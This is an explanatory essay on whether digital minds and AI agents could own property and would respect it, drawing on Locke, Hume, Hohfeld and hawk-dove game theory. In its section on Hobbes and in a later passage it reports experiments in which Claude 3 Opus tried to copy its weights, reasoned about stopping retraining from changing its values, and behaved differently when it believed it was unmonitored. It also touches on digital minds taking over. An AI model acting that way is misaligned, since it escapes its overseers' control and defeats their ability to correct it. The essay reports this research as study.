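# Why people respect property, and whether digital minds and AI agents would have it and honour it

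## Property, contract and protection, and what changes when a party is software

Private law is the body of rules on property, contract and civil wrongs between private parties. Most people follow most of these rules even when they could break them without being caught, and philosophers, lawyers and economists have offered several explanations. Nearly all of these explanations start from human beings. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether copied from a brain or built by training. Since the 1990s a few writers have asked whether such minds would own things and whether they would respect other people's property.

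Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act in the world, agrees to clean up a shipping company's customs records. In return, it will get 500 hours of computing time on the company's machines. The agent does the work, and a manager credits the hours to an account in the agent's name. After the agent has used 100 hours, head office cancels the account and gives the other 400 to a different project.

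The case may not stay hypothetical for long. According to CBS News' *AI agents could soon work, earn money and operate without a boss*, the computer scientist Dawn Song thinks agents could soon earn money without human oversight. But Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which seven models earned nothing.

The company broke a contract if it had only promised the hours, but took the agent's property if the hours belonged to the agent. If an AI agent cannot own anything or hold anyone to a promise, the company has wronged at most the person or firm behind the agent, and possibly nobody. It is also unclear who would act on the agent's behalf, and the company can switch the agent off if it runs on the company's machines.

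### A claim against everyone and a claim against one party

A property right is a claim to control a thing that people in general, including strangers, have to respect. A contract is an agreement that binds only its parties and that some third party or penalty can enforce. Merrill and Smith (2001), in *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?*, distinguish the two by who has the duty. Someone who comes to a fenced field knows not to enter it or take anything from it, even with no idea who owns it. An employer's duty to pay wages falls on that employer alone. Merrill and Smith add that property comes in a fixed set of forms because so many strangers have to understand it easily, whereas the parties to a contract have far more freedom to write their own terms.

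In the shipping case, this determines who owes the agent a duty. If the company merely owed the agent 400 hours, the agent's complaint is against the company, and the team that received the hours can use them. If the agent owned the hours, that team and everyone else must leave them alone. If the hours carry a tag marking them as taken, a stranger can honour it without knowing whether the holder is a person, a firm or a program. That could help digital owners a good deal, since strangers would not have to like them or even know they exist. But people would first have to accept a digital mind's tag as a mark of ownership, and Merrill and Smith's argument does not guarantee that they would.

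Property gives an owner, above all, the right to say no. The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Property*, compares ownership to a tree, with the right to exclude others as its trunk and the rights to sell, lend or bequeath as branches. A woman can own a bicycle even if she may not lend it, but she does not own it in any normal sense if she has no right to stop her neighbour from lending it out.

Compensation afterwards is usually a poor substitute for that right. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, a 1997 Wisconsin case that Schmidtz retells, a company hauled a home across Jacque's land after Jacque had refused permission. It did no significant damage, and a lower court awarded one dollar. The state's supreme court held that the penalty for deliberate trespass must be large enough to deter. Lawyers distinguish a property rule, which requires a user to get permission beforehand, from a liability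 rule, which lets the user go ahead and pay later. If head office offered the agent the market price of 400 hours, that would settle the matter under a liability rule but not under a property rule, because paying afterwards does not replace the permission head office needed.

An owner does not need a perfect title to exclude others. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), another of Schmidtz's cases, a chimney sweep found a ring and took it to an appraiser, who kept the jewel. The sweep was not the ring's rightful owner, but the court held that possession gave him a good claim against someone who took it from him without consent. An AI agent might have a similar claim against a later taker, even if no court had settled its title. The sweep could sue, but whether an AI agent could depends on legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, as companies do.

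### Rights and liberties

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919) complained in *Hohfeld on Rights* that people use the word "right" for several different things. In the strict sense, one party's right is another party's duty. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off. A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is only the absence of a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of a shell on a beach. A walker may pick it up because she has no duty to leave it, but she has no complaint if someone else reaches it first.

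In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and an owner wrongs nobody by gripping the dish so tightly that X gets none.

An AI agent could easily be in X's position. If the company had merely let the agent use some idle machines, the agent had a liberty to run there, and head office did not wrong it by ending the arrangement.

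Schmidtz describes a property right as a liberty to use a thing plus the ability to prohibit others from using it. Hohfeld's scheme is stricter, because a person can have one without the other. If X owns a salad and promises Y never to eat it, X has given up the liberty to eat it with respect to Y, but can still insist that Y keep off the salad. The looser description causes few problems for bicycles, but the stricter one may be needed for digital minds. An upload might own a computer, promise a creditor not to run on it, and still be entitled to keep the creditor out.

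On the Stanford Encyclopedia's analysis, the owner of an ordinary computer has a liberty to use it and a claim that everybody else leave it alone. She also has powers to lend, abandon or sell it, and an immunity, which means that other people cannot give her claim away. The immunity is probably where the agent is weakest. If the terms of the account let the company cancel it at will, head office extinguished the agent's claim to the hours rather than violating it. The agent's loss is the same, but it has weaker grounds for complaint. Human owners have a similar gap in their protection against the state. Where that gap is wide, they face expropriation, the taking of property by force or by a change in the law, without agreed payment.

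### Who enforces a claim

In *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, the property scholar Robert Ellickson regards it as deeply misleading to treat the state as the main source of order, as legal scholars tend to do. His list of enforcers starts with conscience, since people who have absorbed a rule punish themselves with guilt for breaking it, and ends with the state.

The wronged party can act alone. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the economist David Friedman imagines two neighbours with no court to turn to. One offers the other, who has an axe, a bushel of apples to fell a tree that shades his orchard, and then refuses to pay. The axeman is no stronger than before, but his threat to cut down the orchard is easier to believe because he now has more reason to carry it out and the owner has less reason to resist. The AI agent is in the axeman's position, having finished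 its work, but it may have no comparable threat to make. It can refuse the company's next job, but can do little else if it runs on the company's machines.

Neighbours can also enforce a claim by gossiping about the offender, shunning them or using rougher means. Ellickson studied ranchers in Shasta County, California, whose cattle strayed onto one another's land. Local norms forbade them to sue over trespassing cattle, but allowed lawsuits when a vehicle hit an animal on a public highway. So the neighbours decided which disputes could go to court, as well as punishing offenders. In the shipping case, the neighbours would be other agents and suppliers, who might demand payment in advance from the company if they heard what had happened and cared.

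A surprising amount of enforcement comes from organisations. At the 2014 World Cup, the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit the Italian defender Giorgio Chiellini. Brazilian prosecutors did nothing, Chiellini did not sue, and Ellickson found no sign that opponents took revenge in the next two years. FIFA, the association that runs the tournament, banned Suárez from football for four months and from nine matches with his national team, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. A private arbitration body upheld the penalties less than two months after the bite.

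A protection firm is hired to defend its clients' claims and settle disputes with other firms' clients. FIFA is similar, but Chiellini had not hired it, and its contracts already bound Suárez to accept its procedures. A firm hired by the AI agent would have a harder job than FIFA, because the shipping company may never have agreed to the firm's rules.

That leaves the state, with its courts and police. A court would have to decide, before anything else, who the claimant was.

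### Minds that run on other people's machines

An upload, or "em", is a digital mind made by copying a particular human brain. Unlike AI agents, uploads do not exist yet. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how somebody might make one. Researchers would learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models were good enough, the software would behave as the person had, even if nobody understood how the brain works on any larger scale.

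This is still a long way off. Hundreds of scientists needed six years to map the brain of a fly, and researchers expect a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute at MIT. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that a human brain has about a million times more neurons than a fly's. In March 2026 a company's demonstration circulated online as a "fruit fly upload", which Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* attributed to misunderstanding.

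An upload would begin with a particular person's habits and motives, including whatever makes people respect property. An AI agent has the goals its training produced, which may differ from the ones its makers wanted.

In other respects the two are alike, and unlike people, in that their owners or operators can copy, pause, edit and move them. Hanson pointed out that a computer could read out an upload's state and store it as a backup, send it down a communication line, or write it into a second machine. The second machine's copy would begin identical to the original and then diverge, and courts or legislators would have to decide which of the two is responsible for a crime or a debt. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that someone with access could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals.

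All of them also need hardware, which somebody owns. In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, and competition from copies pushes almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities, so ems work largely to pay for the machines they run on. A human contractor who lost the 400 hours would lose money, but a digital mind that depended on them would stop running, at least until someone gave it another machine.

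The change affects more than the need for rent. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), observed that nobody can take away the satisfactions of another person's mind, and that an attacker can ruin the body but gains nothing from it. Only external possessions can pass to a thief undamaged, and they are also scarce, so Hume thought people needed rules about them in particular.

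The temptation that Hume found in belongings would extend to their owner if the owner were software, because a thief could carry off the mind itself in working order. Hanson imagined pirates who steal one copy of an upload and torture millions of further copies into working for them. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping. They also note that a conqueror who massacres a human population destroys what it produced, while one who replaces a digital population keeps the machines and their output.

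Ownership of the hardware can also harm the mind inside it. The right to exclude lets a computer's owner keep strangers out and so hide whatever happens inside. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers that can house digital minds. If they are right, protecting digital minds would require somewhat weakening the right of those computers' owners to exclude others.

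### Three questions, and two ways to ask them

Whether people would grant digital minds property, whether digital minds would respect one another's property, and whether they would respect human property are separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Agents might keep careful accounts among themselves and still treat human savings as free to take, or they might honour human claims while holding none of their own.

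The economist Bryan Caplan is pessimistic about whether people would grant property rights to digital minds. He argued on Econlib (2016) that neither most people nor their legal systems would see ems as human. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could enslave the copies. Caplan's view that people would lack sympathy for ems is plausible, but ems may not need sympathy to own property, since companies own a great deal and few people feel sympathy for them.

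Hanson argued in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the rights to control one's pain, actions and income are separate property rights, and that a slave is someone for whom another party owns all three. On this view, an AI agent could be given some of these rights without the others. It might keep its earnings but have no say over whether its operator copies it.

Humans have the most to lose if their property is insecure. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of them to live out a normal lifespan. This danger would exist even if digital minds bore humans no ill will.

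Each question can be answered with a forecast or with a moral judgement. Hume separated the two, asking first how people came to have rules of property and then why they regard keeping those rules as a virtue. James Buchanan, who set out in *Constitutional Contract* to explain how property could emerge from self-interest, warned that it is very tempting to slip into moral claims at this point. Caplan's prediction about ems is a forecast, so someone could accept it and still believe that ems deserve full ownership of themselves.

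Friedman points out that almost any piece of land has probably passed through an unjust seizure since somebody first cleared it, yet billions of people respect the present owners' claims. That is a reason to separate the moral case for a claim from whether people honour it. A strong moral case for the agent's 400 hours would likewise not be enough to make head office give them back.

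## Moral and economic justifications of property, and which of them depend on being human

The main arguments for property rest on premises about what owners are like, what they want and what they can do to one another. More of these premises are usually true of uploads than of AI agents, because uploads inherit human motives.

### Labour and self-ownership

John Locke believed that God gave the earth to people in common. In his *Second Treatise* (1689), he asked how anyone could come to own part of it without everyone else's consent. He began with the premise that people own their bodies, and so their labour. He argued that someone who works on an unowned thing joins their labour to it and so comes to own it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. In his example, a man who gathers acorns in a wood owns them as soon as he picks them up, and would have starved if he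 had needed everyone's consent first.

Locke's argument applies only to things that nobody owns yet. The customs records belonged to the shipping company before the agent touched them, so cleaning them up did not make the agent their owner, and its claim to the 400 hours depends on the company's promise. Locke's argument would matter more if an agent wrote a useful program on its own initiative.

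Self-ownership is the hardest premise for an AI agent to satisfy, because an agent begins as somebody's asset, whereas an upload remembers a life in which nobody else had a right to its body. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes AI agents as valuable property in their own right, and recommends clear ownership so that someone is responsible for each agent.

Locke counted "the Turfs my Servant has cut" as his own property and, in the same sentence, the grass his horse had bitten. A developer could use either comparison to claim what its agent produces, but the two differ in what the developer would owe the agent. The servant agreed to hand over the turfs for wages, so his master owes him those wages, while a horse has agreed to nothing and is owed decent treatment at most. The agent that worked in return for 500 hours of computing time looks more like the servant, if it can make agreements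 at all.

The developer also laboured when it trained the model. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that engineers write the training algorithm but not the model's concepts or rules of behaviour, which form as the algorithm adjusts billions of numbers to reduce prediction errors. This probably does not defeat the developer's claim to the model, since a farmer does not design the inside of a grain of wheat either, and Locke still holds that the farmer owns the crop.

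A developer's claim to a model does not automatically extend to everything the model later produces. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) makes a similar point about people who use image generators. On its reading of Locke, rights are proportional to the work done, so a user might own the prompt and any later changes made by hand, but not the whole picture. If the same limit applies to developers, either nobody owns some of what agents produce, or the agent's own activity counts as labour.

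Whether an AI agent's work counts as labour depends on why labour matters. Locke sometimes treats labour as toil, and says that someone who covets improved land wants the benefit of another's "Pains". An AI agent that feels no strain has no pains to reward. But Locke also estimated that labour accounts for nine tenths, or even ninety-nine hundredths, of the value of useful things. If labour matters because it creates value, an agent's work counts as much as anybody's. In Schmidtz's modern version of the argument, Bob needs only a slightly better claim to a field than those who come after him, not a special bond with the soil. If Bob alone cleared and planted the field, only he can take the harvest without seizing the fruits of someone else's work. An AI agent could have the same kind of claim, unless its developer or the owner of its hardware had a better one.

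Locke's condition that people leave enough for others would restrict digital minds sooner than it restricted his farmers. He thought that taking land harmed nobody because one man could work only a small part of the earth, but ten thousand copies of a digital mind could work much more. Locke also held that nobody may keep more than he can use before it spoils. Unused computing time spoils at once, so an agent that hoarded machines and left them idle would break this rule.

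Schmidtz defends first comers by replying that latecomers gain from the work of earlier owners, who made the economy hundreds of times more productive. If humans still had something to trade, they could gain from digital owners in the same way.

### Whether a mind with an owner can own anything

Locke's theory suggests that something owned by someone else can still have property of its own. As Schmidtz explains, Locke thought that people are God's property, but that no other human may decide how a person uses his or her body. A digital mind could likewise belong to its developer and still have claims against everyone else. If a stranger drained an agent's account, the agent could object to the theft even if its developer would have been entitled to take what was in it.

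The agent's position against its own developer is much weaker. Even if the agent may keep its earnings, as Hanson's scheme allows, a developer who can edit the agent can take the money and remove the agent's objections to losing it. So the agent's ownership means little unless a court or some other outsider can restrain the developer.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) treats even self-running AI as property. If the AI has no traceable creator and sits on a server that only one person or firm uses, that party would own it. In other cases, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody could become the owner. This is close to Locke's rule that whoever gathers wild acorns owns them.

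*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. The paper suggests that the law could make such an AI a legal person, so that a court could seize its operating capital. The aim is to have someone to hold accountable, but the proposal also implies that the capital belonged to the AI.

### Scarcity, limited generosity and incentives

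Hume thought that property was justified entirely by its usefulness. He argued that because goods are scarce and thieves can carry them off, and because people care more about themselves and their friends than about strangers, everyone does better if possession is stable. This argument does not depend on self-ownership. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume tested it by removing its premises. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would call anything "mine", just as nobody claims the air. If everyone loved others as much as themselves, they would need neither boundary stones nor promises.

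Digital minds would have limited hardware and electricity, so they would need rules about both. Software is different, because when one agent copies another's program, both have it.

Humans have limited generosity, and uploads would inherit it. In AI agents it depends on training, and a developer who trained perfectly benevolent agents would have little need for contracts with them. But even unselfish agents can favour the people they work for, so two agents working for rival companies have reason to take computing time from each other. A thousand copies serving the same client might share everything, as Hume thought married couples nearly did.

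Hume also thought that in extreme want, such as after a shipwreck, it is no crime to seize whatever will keep one alive. In Hanson's forecast, most ems earn little more than the cost of running, so even a modest fall in wages could put many of them in this position. Hume's argument would then give them no reason to refrain from seizing other people's machines.

Hume also argued that people should keep what their skill and industry produce, because this encourages them to work. This argument holds for uploads, but a developer might train an AI agent to work just as hard without reward. If the training succeeds, letting the agent keep its earnings does not make it work harder, and the argument instead supports the developer's ownership of those earnings, since profit encourages the developer.

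Training does not always succeed, however. Sekatskaya stresses that safety training makes some behaviours more or less likely but does not write fixed limits into a model's code. An agent that ends up with goals its developer did not intend may want computing time to pursue them, and may respond to payment much as a person would. The incentive argument for letting AI agents own things is therefore strongest for agents whose training went wrong.

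Usefulness may not fully explain why even humans respect property. Ekkehart Schlicht (1995), in *Hume's Counterpoint*, points to Hume's suspicion that "imagination" fixes most of the detailed rules of property. People grow attached to what they have long possessed, so they readily agree that everyone should keep what they already hold. They also like general rules enough to follow them even when doing so is no longer useful. Schlicht's example is that people prefer the rule "never tell a lie" to a rule that permits undetectable lies, even though the second would produce better results. An upload would presumably keep these habits, but an AI agent without them might see the value of property in general and still take things whenever nobody would notice.

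### Side effects and the fur trade

Harold Demsetz's *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) tries to explain when property appears, not whether it is just. People who use a shared resource often impose costs on others. Private owners bear more of these costs themselves and collect more of the benefits. Demsetz concluded that property rights arise when the gain from controlling such side effects exceeds the cost of setting up and policing ownership.

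His main example, drawn from research by the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, was the Montagnais, who hunted in the forests around Quebec. Every beaver that one hunter killed left fewer for the others. While people hunted mainly for food, this effect was too small to be worth controlling, and Leacock found no private hunting land in Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s. Then the fur trade made beaver more valuable and hunting more intense. By the early eighteenth century, groups were allotting themselves temporary hunting grounds about two leagues square, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to show boundaries. By the middle of the century, the territories were fairly stable. A starving man could still eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

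Demsetz contrasted these forests with the southwestern plains, where no similar rights developed. The animals there had less commercial value and wandered too widely for anyone to keep them on one piece of land. This contrast makes his explanation more convincing than the timing alone would, but a gain to the whole group does not explain why individual hunters stopped trespassing. The anthropologist Frank Speck reported that families on the Labrador Peninsula retaliated against trespassers, which may have helped deter them.

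This argument doesn't require the hunters to be human. Agents that draw on a shared pool of computing time would crowd one another out too, and a computer can meter use and refuse access with far less effort than a family needs to patrol a forest. But Demsetz also argued that common owners could agree to use less if negotiation and policing took no time or effort. If agents could bargain with thousands of others in seconds and check that the others kept their word, they would have less need to divide the pool.

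Demsetz's argument also gives little reason to protect the property of a mind that has no influence over the rules. If cancelling the 400 hours harms only the agent, those who could protect the hours have little to gain by doing so.

### Keeping promises

Hume justified contracts the same way he justified property. He argued that people should keep their promises because the trust this creates benefits almost everyone. This argument gives a company a reason to keep its promise to an AI agent if breaking it would damage the company's reputation, but little reason to keep a promise that nobody else knows about.

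Reliance is a more direct reason. Someone who leads another party to count on a promise and then deliberately breaks it can leave that party worse off than if there had been no promise. The agent worked expecting 500 hours and received 100, so this reason applies to it as long as it can be worse off at all.

The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, explains how such expectations come to feel like moral obligations. People resent a deliberate, harmful act that frustrates an expectation they had good reason to hold, and bystanders who follow the same rule sympathise with them. An upload would presumably feel this resentment. An AI agent may not feel it, and bystanders may not sympathise with the agent either, because they may not care what happens to a program.

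People can also rely on promises that AI agents make. But a developer might retrain an agent before its promise is due, and the retrained agent may no longer have any motive to keep it. Humans also change their minds, but seldom because someone else has directly altered them.

### Defending claims together

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people want to survive and that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Without a common power to restrain them, they live in fear of one another. They therefore have reason to accept a ruler who protects them, and secure property depends on that protection. Hume doubted that this war of all against all ever existed, since people grow up in families that teach them rules. But he agreed that an honest man who fell among ruffians would have to arm himself with any sword he could seize, whoever owned it.

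Some AI models behave as if they satisfy the premise about survival, or something like it. Sekatskaya cites 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make it up, to another location 35 to 80 per cent of the time. The rate was only 0.5 per cent when the researchers had not told it about a new training objective. In one log, the model reasoned about how to stop retraining from altering its values, which looks more like protecting its goals than fearing death.

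Hobbes's premise that people are a danger to one another fits digital minds less well. A company has little to fear from an agent it can switch off, and no single human would be much of a threat to a mind with a thousand backups in different countries.

Robert Nozick's argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from people's right to defend themselves and their property, rather than from fear. They may get others to help or hire an agency to do it, but the agency acquires only the rights its clients already had. An upload that owned itself could therefore hire an agency on the same terms as anyone else. If an AI agent has no right to resist its developer, an agency it hired would have none either, though the agency might still defend the AI's hours against a stranger.

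### Creatures too weak to make their resentment felt

On Hobbes's argument, nobody has reason to make peace with a creature that poses no danger. Hume accepted a similar conclusion. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humans would owe them kindness but not justice, and that the creatures could not own anything against their masters' will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." For Hume, justice has no basis except its usefulness, and rules of property would serve no purpose here because the strong gain nothing by restraining themselves towards creatures that cannot retaliate.

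The shipping company's agent is close to this position, since it held its hours only for as long as head office allowed. But if digital minds became so powerful that human resentment could not hurt them, the same argument would let them decide whether humans kept their savings. Anyone who relies on Hume to deny property to weak AIs therefore accepts a premise that would also deny it to humans if they became the weaker party. Humans might not be able to count on kindness either, because Hume based it on compassion, which a trained mind may not have.

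Hume's own examples give some reason to distrust the condition. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had "tempted" them to imagine themselves in this position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The stronger party usually decides whether others are too weak to be owed justice, and it has an interest in deciding that they are, even when they are not.

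Hume also noted that men in many nations had made women incapable of owning property. Annette Baier thinks he had women in mind throughout the passage (*Hume on Resentment*, 1980). She points out that children can have rights under rules they had no part in making. On her charitable reading, Hume meant only that the weak cannot depend on the rules of the strong to protect them.

Sugden defends Hume by arguing that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. A father's duty to look after his children is no weaker than his duty to repay a debt, and the law required British parishes in Hume's day to support the destitute out of local property taxes. This makes Hume's view less harsh, but receiving relief is still different from owning property. A pensioner whose savings had gone to an AI in exchange for a daily ration would have support but would no longer own the savings.

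Several philosophers reject the condition of rough equality. Andrew Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010) summarises Brian Barry's objection that a much stronger party can dominate instead of cooperating. A theory based only on mutual advantage then permits rules that seem deeply unjust.

Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, describes Sesha, a disabled woman in her late twenties who loves music and returns her parents' affection, but who will never walk, talk or read. Parties who bargained only for mutual advantage would have no reason to include her. Nussbaum concludes that this is a flaw in social contract theory, and adds that old age and illness make most people similarly dependent for part of their lives.

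Nussbaum's reply protects weak humans better than it protects weak AIs. She thinks human dignity is the dignity of a certain sort of animal, and that a being who was not mortal and vulnerable could not have it. An AI agent is vulnerable if its host can delete it, but it is not an animal. John Rawls's theory may be more helpful to AIs, although Nussbaum criticises it for keeping Hume's condition. According to Lister, Rawls held that people owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, which could include a capable AI agent even if it were weak.

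Sugden describes how a practice that the strong set up for themselves could come to include the weak. In his model, workers contribute to a collection whenever one of them falls sick, and those who refuse lose their own claim to help. The group can also agree to help members who are never able to contribute. Everyone still has reason to follow the rule, as long as there are not too many such members. A rich digital economy might be able to support humans as members of this kind. But the digital minds would need some reason to include them, and Sugden's explanation of why the weak are included relies on humane feeling and the human habit of extending rules to new cases.

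Lister thinks some duties depend on reciprocity, but he distinguishes people who cannot reciprocate from people who will not. He is writing about the fair sharing of wealth, and thinks the duties not to kill or torture do not depend on reciprocity. If his distinction also applied to property, an owner being too weak to reciprocate would not justify taking an AI's hours or a human's savings, but an owner who refused to respect other people's claims might lose some protection.

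It would be hard to tell which AI agents were willing to reciprocate. In experiments Sekatskaya cites, Claude 3 Opus behaved differently when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, because these rights could prevent massive harms. It also warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over. So even if justice entitled digital minds to property, people might have good reason to limit how much those minds could acquire until there was better evidence of the minds' intentions.

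## Game theory of why owners are respected without police

Game theory deals only with the first of Hume's two questions about property, which is how people came to have the rules. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models of property assume that everyone acts in their own interest and that no court or police officer will step in. They are meant to show why people can still do better by leaving an owner alone.

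### Owners and intruders

The best-known model comes from biology. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked how two animals would settle a contest over something they both want, such as a territory. An animal that plays "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured. One that plays "dove" displays but retreats if attacked.

Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury is worth −10. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other is injured, so each gets −3 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the prize and the dove gets nothing. Two doves settle the matter without injury, and each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each gets 2 on average.

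A population of doves would not last, because a single hawk among them would get 4 from every contest while the doves got 2 from each other. A population of hawks would not last either, because they would average −3 against each other while a single dove among them got 0. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk gets 4 − 7p on average and a dove gets 2 − 2p. These are equal when p is 0.4, which is the prize divided by the cost of injury. So 40 per cent of the animals play hawk, or each animal plays hawk 40 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 if they all played dove.

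Now suppose that one of the two animals arrived first, and that both know which. An animal can then follow an owner rule: fight if you are the owner, and yield if you are the intruder. If each animal is the owner half the time, the general formulas on a slide from the University of Maryland give these averages:

| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against the owner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
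| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Owner rule | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

Animals that follow the owner rule never fight each other, so they average 2. A hawk among them gets the prize when it is the owner but has to fight for it when it is the intruder, and averages 0.5. A dove gets nothing as an intruder and has to share as an owner, so it averages 1. Neither can spread, because both average less than 2. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if nobody can do better by departing from it when almost everyone else follows it.

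The rule can also spread from a few followers. In the mixed population of hawks and doves, the first animal to follow it averages 1.2, the same as its neighbours. But followers average 2 against each other, while the hawks and doves average only 0.8 against followers. Followers therefore do better than the rest as soon as there are a few of them.

The owner does not have to be stronger than the intruder or need the territory more. Arriving first works like a coin toss that both animals can see. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between two animals would be as irrelevant to the fight as a coin toss, but wanted to show that even an irrelevant difference could settle it. The result is a convention, a pattern that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do.

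The opposite rule, fighting as an intruder and yielding as an owner, is just as stable. If everyone follows it, followers again get 2, hawks 0.5 and doves 1. The basic model therefore explains why animals would settle contests by some rule, but not why the rule would favour owners. According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, this "anti-private-property" pattern is almost nonexistent in nature, and theorists can explain its rarity only by adding another difference between owners and intruders to the model.

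Maynard Smith and Parker identified one such difference. An owner may have more to lose, for instance because it has built a nest. They analysed a contest won by whichever animal holds out longer, and found that a population that initially ignored ownership could evolve the owner rule but not its opposite. The evidence from real animals is mixed, and *Game theory in biology* reports that later work did not confirm a well-known experiment on butterflies.

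Some digital property, like a nest, is worth more to its owner than to a newcomer. One example is a computer on which an agent has stored its data and tuned its programs. The shipping company's 400 hours are different, because the other project can use them just as well.

### Cheap fights and intruders with nothing to lose

The owner rule fails if a player gains more from the prize than it loses from an injury. If an injury takes away 3 points instead of 10, a hawk among followers of the rule averages 2.25 points, more than their 2, and everyone ends up fighting. This could matter a good deal for digital minds, because a mind with a recent backup loses only a few hours of memory when an enemy destroys the running copy. A fight that would deter a human might not deter such a mind, though it would still have something to fear if it could also lose its hardware.

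Fights also return when the parties misjudge their roles. If two agents hold conflicting records of who reserved a machine, each may think it owns the machine, and both will defend it.

A more serious problem is that the rule itself changes the stakes. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that where everyone respects ownership, owners keep their territories for a long time, so winning one is worth more. A non-owner may never get one. If territories last, only owners can breed, and vacancies are rare, an animal without a territory has almost nothing to lose by attacking, even if it will probably die. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

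A rule based on age avoids the problem if it favours the old. If the young always give way to the old, a young animal has a reason to avoid injury, because others will give way to it when it is older. A rule that favoured the young would break down, because the old would have nothing to gain by waiting.

*Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* finds, more optimistically, that respect for possession can last as long as each party has some chance, however small, of being an owner. The numbers above seem to support this, since an intruder that attacks an owner can expect −3 however rarely it owns anything itself. But that figure counts an injury as a loss of 10, and Grafen's point is that an animal without prospects has less than 10 to lose.

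An AI agent that wants computing time for its own purposes, but can never legally own anything, gains nothing from a rule that protects owners. It may still follow the rule for fear that its operator will shut it down. Humans therefore have a selfish reason to let such an agent own something. This reason does not apply to an agent that wants nothing for itself.

### Hume's rowers

Hume described conventions of this kind two centuries before biologists modelled them mathematically. In his example, two men row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each rows because the other does, and would stop if the other stopped. Hume thought that languages and the use of gold and silver as money arose in the same way.

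Hume thought property did too. Each of us sees that it is in our interest to leave the other's goods alone, provided the other does the same. Nobody has to promise, and he held that promises themselves depend on earlier conventions. The rule takes hold slowly, as people find out what happens when they break it and come to expect restraint from one another. He thought no other passion was strong enough to hold greed in check, but that greed itself leads people to hold back once they notice that they get more in a peaceful society than in a violent one.

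Rowing is an easier case than property, however, because a rower who stops pulling gains a short rest and his companion notices at once, while a thief gains the goods and may not be noticed. The rowers show that people can coordinate without a promise, but not that they will keep to the arrangement when they could break it in secret.

 

People also have to agree on who owns what. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume started from the rule that everyone should keep what they already hold. He rejected giving each thing to whoever could use it best, because several people might need the same thing equally and everyone would judge in their own favour. People's attachment to familiar things, which Schlicht emphasises, makes Hume's rule easier to accept. AI agents might lack this attachment, but they could still see who holds what.

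If present possession stayed the only rule, a thief would own whatever he stole. So Hume added other rules, such as first possession, long possession and inheritance. He also added accession, which gives the owner of a garden its fruit. His examples of accession include "the work of our slaves", and the same habit of mind would assign an AI agent's output to the agent's owner.

### Refusing to pay five dollars a week

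David Friedman tried to explain why people defend their rights even when giving in would be cheaper. In a later, simpler version of his argument, he imagines a neighbour who plans to dump his rubbish over your fence. Clearing it up would take ten or twenty dollars' worth of effort a week, and getting the city to stop him would cost considerably more. The neighbour offers not to do it if you pay him five dollars a week.

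Friedman predicts that you will refuse, and will spend far more than five dollars a week on stopping him if he goes ahead. If you pay, there is no obvious limit to what he or anyone else might demand next. If people know that you will resist such demands even when resisting costs more than paying, they have little reason to make them, so you seldom have to resist. Friedman compares this to a bird that attacks more fiercely the further an intruder comes into its territory. A fight to the death would be bad for both birds, so the intruder usually leaves once it sees that the owner is committed to fighting.

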